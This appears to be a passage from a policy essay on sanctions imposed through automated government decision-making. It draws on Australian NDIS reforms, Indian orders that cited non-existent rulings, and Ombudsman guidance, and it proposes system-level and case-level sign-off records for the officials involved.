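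The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the power modestly, as allowing computers to do "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims and payments, with appropriate safeguards and oversight. That is a good reason to automate payments, but it does little to justify such a broad definition. The government could reply that even a routine payment may require someone to be satisfied that a claim is valid, but the bill could have listed those payments.

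Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the minister could automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement, and that automated decisions would be harder to review. In its submission to the Senate inquiry, the Human Technology Institute (2026), a Sydney research centre he co-directs, criticised "hidden limitations" on internal and external review. It also called for more safeguards and for a general law on automated decisions in government.

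The bill changed only slightly on this point. The House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. That leaves people very little time to get a system changed after reading about it. The House also required an independent review of the reforms in 2029, which must cover rights to review and appeal.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the Senate's changes and lists none on automation. To speed up decisions, the Senate allowed officials at Executive Level 2 to impose one of the scheme's sanctions, an order banning an unsafe provider or worker. It also required the agency running the scheme to notify people of a debt and the reason for it, let them respond, and explain any decision to recover the money.

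Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026), and it became law the next day (abilityNEWS, 2026). The power to automate evaluative determinations therefore appears to have survived. In aged care, however, the Senate had passed a bill requiring such tools to support rather than replace assessors' professional judgement, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported on it.

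### Penalties based on rulings that don't exist

Leaving a decision to an official does not guarantee that the official exercises any judgement. In March 2025 India's National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses tax online without meeting the taxpayer, put the income of the company KMG Wires at 279.1 million rupees. The company had declared 30.9 million. Most of the difference came from loans by its directors, and the assessing officer supported the calculation by citing three court rulings that did not exist.

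The officer had also rejected purchases worth 21.6 million rupees, claiming that a supplier had not answered a notice. But the supplier had confirmed the purchases 19 days before the assessment, in a reply of about 100 pages including supporting documents. In October 2025, the Bombay High Court set aside the assessment and cancelled a notice proposing a penalty based on it. Taxheal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier's Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the judgment.

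The judges warned officials not to rely blindly on results from AI. They did not expressly find that AI had invented the rulings, although ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025) reports this as fact. Either way, an official with legal authority had issued the assessment without checking the rulings or considering the supplier's reply. The court ordered a new decision, to follow a personal hearing and at least seven days' notice of any rulings the officer meant to cite.

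The role of AI is clearer in a later case. In August 2026 a probationary tax officer in the state of Gujarat admitted using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent and irrelevant rulings. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) reports that the state then told its tax officers to check anything AI finds against official sources and to record their own reasoning. The court warned that it would treat violations as contempt.

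Two weeks later, India's Supreme Court set aside a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees that a customs officer had imposed on Vijay Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, found that some of the rulings the officer cited did not exist and that others did not support the officer's points. The High Court had upheld the penalty on a first appeal in January.

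The Supreme Court relied on an earlier judgment that a decision based on invented rulings is no decision at all, even if the rulings did not affect the result. This strict rule could cancel a deserved penalty. The court did not consider whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds. It sent the case to a different officer of the same rank and left any disciplinary action to the authority that had appointed the first officer. If software alone had issued the penalty, the court could still have ordered a new decision, but only the people who built or approved the system could have been disciplined.

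## What should a documented sign-off record?

An official can have full authority over a case without having examined it, as the Indian orders citing non-existent rulings showed. So a useful case sign-off has to record the official's name, what they looked at and why they agreed. A system sign-off has to record why the software was fit to issue sanctions. Australia has detailed official guidance on both, but agencies don't have to follow it, and the government has not yet replaced it with a law.

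### Australia's guidance and proposals

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025), which updates advice first published in 2007, recommends that software keep an audit trail, a log of the steps that led to each decision, which users cannot alter. The log should start with the legal authority for the decision and show who made the final choice and when. If the law leaves a judgement to an official, the system should alert them to this and record their reasoning. The agency should also be able to compare the log with its delegations to identify anyone who approved a sanction they had no power to impose.

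The guide's checklist is not mandatory. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, writes in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that it is unclear whether any department complies with it. She points out that a separate federal policy requires an accountable official for each use of AI but excludes software that only follows fixed rules. By her account, such software makes up most government automation, including Robodebt.

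In its 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 laws that authorise automated decisions. Only some of these laws add safeguards. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions. The department finished consulting the public in January 2025. In July 2026 the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). In September the Attorney-General's spokesperson said consultations were continuing.

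Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Her policy paper proposes that a human be accountable for how each high-risk system works, and that a human check each high-risk decision and be free to override it. These proposals come close to requiring both system sign-off and case sign-off. Her examples of high-risk uses include cancelling a benefit payment. A machine-written summary on a parliamentary tracking site, OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), adds that the bill would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements and would let the Ombudsman audit their systems. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because the government is developing its own safeguards.

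### Approving the system

A system sign-off should record at least the legal rule as coded, the threshold, the tested error rate and the conditions for switching the software off.

The guide recommends linking each rule in the software to the section of the Act that it implements, so that whoever signs can read the two side by side. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, this would have shown that the Act used the word "may" where the software had an instruction to cancel every payment. The guide also recommends that the staff responsible for the policy lead tests on cases with a known correct result.

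The record should list the alternative thresholds and their likely effects. An official approving Fresno's limit of 300 gallons an hour could have noted how many more households the city would fine than under a limit of 500, and how many of those additional households were probably not watering a lawn.

The error rate should come from a sample of cases in which the program would impose a penalty, because a program can be accurate overall and still impose many wrongful penalties. Suppose a registry expects to issue 50,000 penalties a year. Its staff check 600 randomly chosen penalty cases by hand and find that the program got 12 wrong, or 2 per cent. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 1.1 and 3.5 per cent, so the registry should expect roughly 600 to 1,700 wrong penalties a year. The person signing is approving those too, and should record why that number is acceptable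 and how the registry will find and cancel them.

The conditions for switching the system off should be specific enough to prevent later arguments. The registry might stop issuing penalties if more than 4 per cent of a monthly sample is wrong, if Parliament amends the statute, or if its lawyers advise in writing that the process may be unlawful. The record should name the person who must then act. The Australian employment department had no such rule and took ten months to pause its cancellations after outside lawyers first raised the problem. The guide also advises agencies to keep staff who can decide cases manually and to plan, before they start using the system, how they would correct errors on a large scale.

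A sign-off should apply to one version of the software. The guide calls for new tests after every modification, and a sign-off that carried over automatically would cover changes the signer had never seen.

Much of this record could be public. Chaney wants agencies to publish test results and their systems' weights. AIIA's *Submission on the Use of Automated Decision Making by Government* (2025), from an Australian technology industry body, prefers audits to a requirement to publish algorithms, but suggests annual reports on error rates and the number of decisions. Those figures would help people judge whether to object to a penalty, though the accuracy of an error rate depends on how well the testers understand the law.

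### Which sanctions need a decision in each case?

Under Canada's directive, whether a human must make the final decision depends on how serious and reversible its effects are. Discretion matters too, because approving a program in advance cannot settle a question that depends on the individual case.

| Sanction | System sign-off | Case sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed fine that the agency can refund, such as €200 for a late return | Yes | If the recipient objects |
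| Small fine that rests on an inference, such as Fresno's water fines | Yes, including how often the inference is wrong | If the recipient objects, and for a random sample of the others |
| Fixed sanction that is hard to undo, such as stopping a benefit | Yes | Before it takes effect, to check the facts and any excuse |
| Discretionary sanction, such as suspending a licence | Yes, for any tool that influences the decision | Before it takes effect, with reasons |

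A small discretionary fine still needs an official's decision, but two sentences of reasons may be enough. In an emergency, an official could sign a short order at once and complete the record within days.

Agencies should judge severity by the effect on the recipient. A fine that is trivial for a company could leave someone on benefits unable to pay the rent, and fifty minor fines that software sends to a small firm on the same day amount to a large one.

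Objections should also reach a person. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises agencies to consider whether to exclude some functions from automation, such as the review of other decisions.

### A record for one suspended licence

The taxi operator with an old fraud conviction and a run of recent complaints needs both kinds of sign-off. In the invented record below, the official suspends his licence for a shorter time than the software recommended.

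| Field | Entry | What a court or auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Power and delegation | Section 14(2): the regulator "may" suspend an unfit operator. Delegation 31 allows suspensions of up to six months. | Whether this official could lawfully impose this sanction |
| Software version | Risk model 4.2 and drafting tool 2.1, both approved on 3 March 2026 | Whether the version had a known fault, and which other cases it affected |
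| Data used | Fraud conviction from 2018; 11 complaints since June; licence history | Whether the data are correct and belong to this operator |
| Provisional view | "Overcharging looks real. Probably a short suspension." Entered before opening the tool's output. | How far the output changed the official's mind |
| Tool's output | Riskiest 1 per cent. Draft finding: unfit, suspend for three months. | Whether the official simply copied it |
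| Evidence checked independently | Court file confirms his identity. Meter data show overcharging on three of five disputed trips. Six complaints come from one customer, who is suing him. Read his written reply. | Whether the checks took place and whether the official overlooked anything |
| Decision and reasons | Suspend for one month. "Three overcharges after a written warning in May show present dishonesty. The conviction is old and adds little. Three months is too harsh for €74 in overcharges." | Whether the official considered what the law requires and acted proportionately |
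| Name and time | R. Lindqvist, senior licensing officer. Opened 14 October, 09:10; signed 20 October, 15:40. | Whom to question, and whether the operator's reply arrived before the decision |

The software can fill in the power, versions, data, output and times automatically, so the official only has to write the provisional view, the checks, the decision and the reasons. The guide would lock the automatic entries but let officials edit the statement of reasons so that the operator who receives it can understand it.

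The independent checks are the best evidence that Lindqvist made the decision. A California law signed in September 2026 takes a similar approach and applies to employers from July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, a human must corroborate the system's output. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) questions what this achieves if the human checks the output using the system's own numbers. Lindqvist would have learned little by rereading the drafting tool's summary of the complaints. The meter data could have shown that the tool was wrong because it came from a separate source.

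The reasons matter most on appeal. If the operator argues that the regulator punished him again for his old conviction, the court can read how much weight Lindqvist gave the conviction. If Lindqvist had written only "I agree with the assessment", the regulator's lawyers would have to construct an explanation afterwards. The guide advises that a statement of reasons should explain why the official chose this decision over the alternatives, and that a printout of the outcome is not enough.

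The version number lets the regulator find every case that used a faulty version of the model. Suppose the regulator discovers that risk model 4.2 counted repeated complaints from one customer as complaints from several. Lindqvist's decision would probably stand, because her reasons did not depend on the score or on the six complaints. A suspension whose only stated ground was the high score would need a new decision.

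If the agency has to prove meaningful human involvement under data protection law, a record like Lindqvist's will be much better evidence than a job description.

Even a complete record can come from an official who had no choice. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that in Australian aged care, even reviewers could not override the funding tool and could only reassess the person and enter the information again. It adds that a later fix applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect". An assessor who thought a result was probably wrong would still have to accept it. The system sign-off should therefore list the outcomes officials can choose, and an auditor should test whether the software accepts each of them, including a decision to impose no sanction.

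### Detecting empty approval

Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence. Auditors can check how often officials override the software, how long they take and whether they catch planted errors, though all three measures can mislead.

An override rate means little unless the auditor knows how often the software is wrong. An official who rejects 10 of 1,000 proposed suspensions may be doing an excellent job if only 10 were wrong. If an independent check suggests that about 50 were wrong, the official missed at least 40 or so. A high rate is harder to interpret, because an official with 100 rejections could have rejected only sound cases and approved all 50 of the wrong ones. Managers should not set a target for overrides, because officials could meet it by rejecting cases at random. The count should include changes to a sanction, or Lindqvist's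 shorter suspension would be counted as agreement.

The time spent on each case is most useful for showing that an official could not have reviewed it, as when someone approves a 40-page file in 30 seconds. But a long time may only mean that the official left the file open over lunch, and an official who decides quickly may have already discussed the case with a colleague. Officials who know they are being timed can also wait before clicking "approve". A log of which documents they opened is somewhat better evidence, although it cannot show that they read them.

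Seeded errors more directly measure what reviewers catch, but they are a poor way to compare individuals. An official who catches 3 of 10 seeded errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent, so an agency should use small tests to judge the whole team and its working conditions. Staff may also learn to recognise the seeded cases, for instance if the names appear in no other database.

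Auditors can test sign-offs by giving a random sample of files to a second official who does not see the tool's output or the first decision. This is a better test than checking whether officials copied the tool's draft into their reasons, now that an official can ask a language model to reword the draft. If the two officials often disagree, the auditor should read those files to find out why. Disagreement alone does not show that the first official approved without thinking, because reasonable people judge fitness differently.

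### Cost, paperwork and blame

If writing up each suspension takes an extra half an hour, 1,000 suspensions a year would take 500 hours, or about a third of one official's working year. That is a small burden compared with the harm of wrongly closing a few businesses. Five minutes on each of 50,000 late-filing penalties would take over 4,000 hours, or about two and a half officials, for little benefit. Agencies can avoid most of that work by requiring case sign-off only for the sanctions that need it. Delay is more serious when an operator is cheating passengers in the meantime, but a short interim order can deal with that.

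Another objection is that officials will fill in the form without thinking. The American rule on tax penalties shows that this risk is real, because a supervisor can satisfy the rule with an email that gives no reasons. No form can make officials think, but an auditor can check a specific claim such as "I compared the meter data for five trips", which isn't possible with a ticked box marked "evidence considered". Having to write a provisional view first also requires the official to form one. This may help with another problem raised by the Attorney-General's Department, that automation can erode officials' skills and make them rely on it more.

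The objection about blame is harder to answer. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Like the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, this person protects the system and its designers. A junior official who signed 300 cases in a morning would fit this description, because the signature makes it easy to overlook whoever set the workload.

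Separate sign-offs divide the responsibility. Lindqvist should answer for whether she read the evidence and gave honest reasons. The person who approved the system should answer for its error rate, its threshold and the number of cases each official must review. The software could add the day's caseload to each record automatically, and officials should be able to note what they had no time or means to check. If an official records that the tool keeps making the same mistake, the person who approved the system should have to reply in writing. During Robodebt, front-line staff reported that the debts were wrong, but a warning recorded this way would also have shown which senior person received it.

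This would not protect officials completely, because the agency keeps the records and decides whom to discipline. An outside auditor with access to both sign-offs, as Chaney proposes for the Ombudsman, could check whether the agency is punishing a reviewer for a fault that someone more senior had approved.
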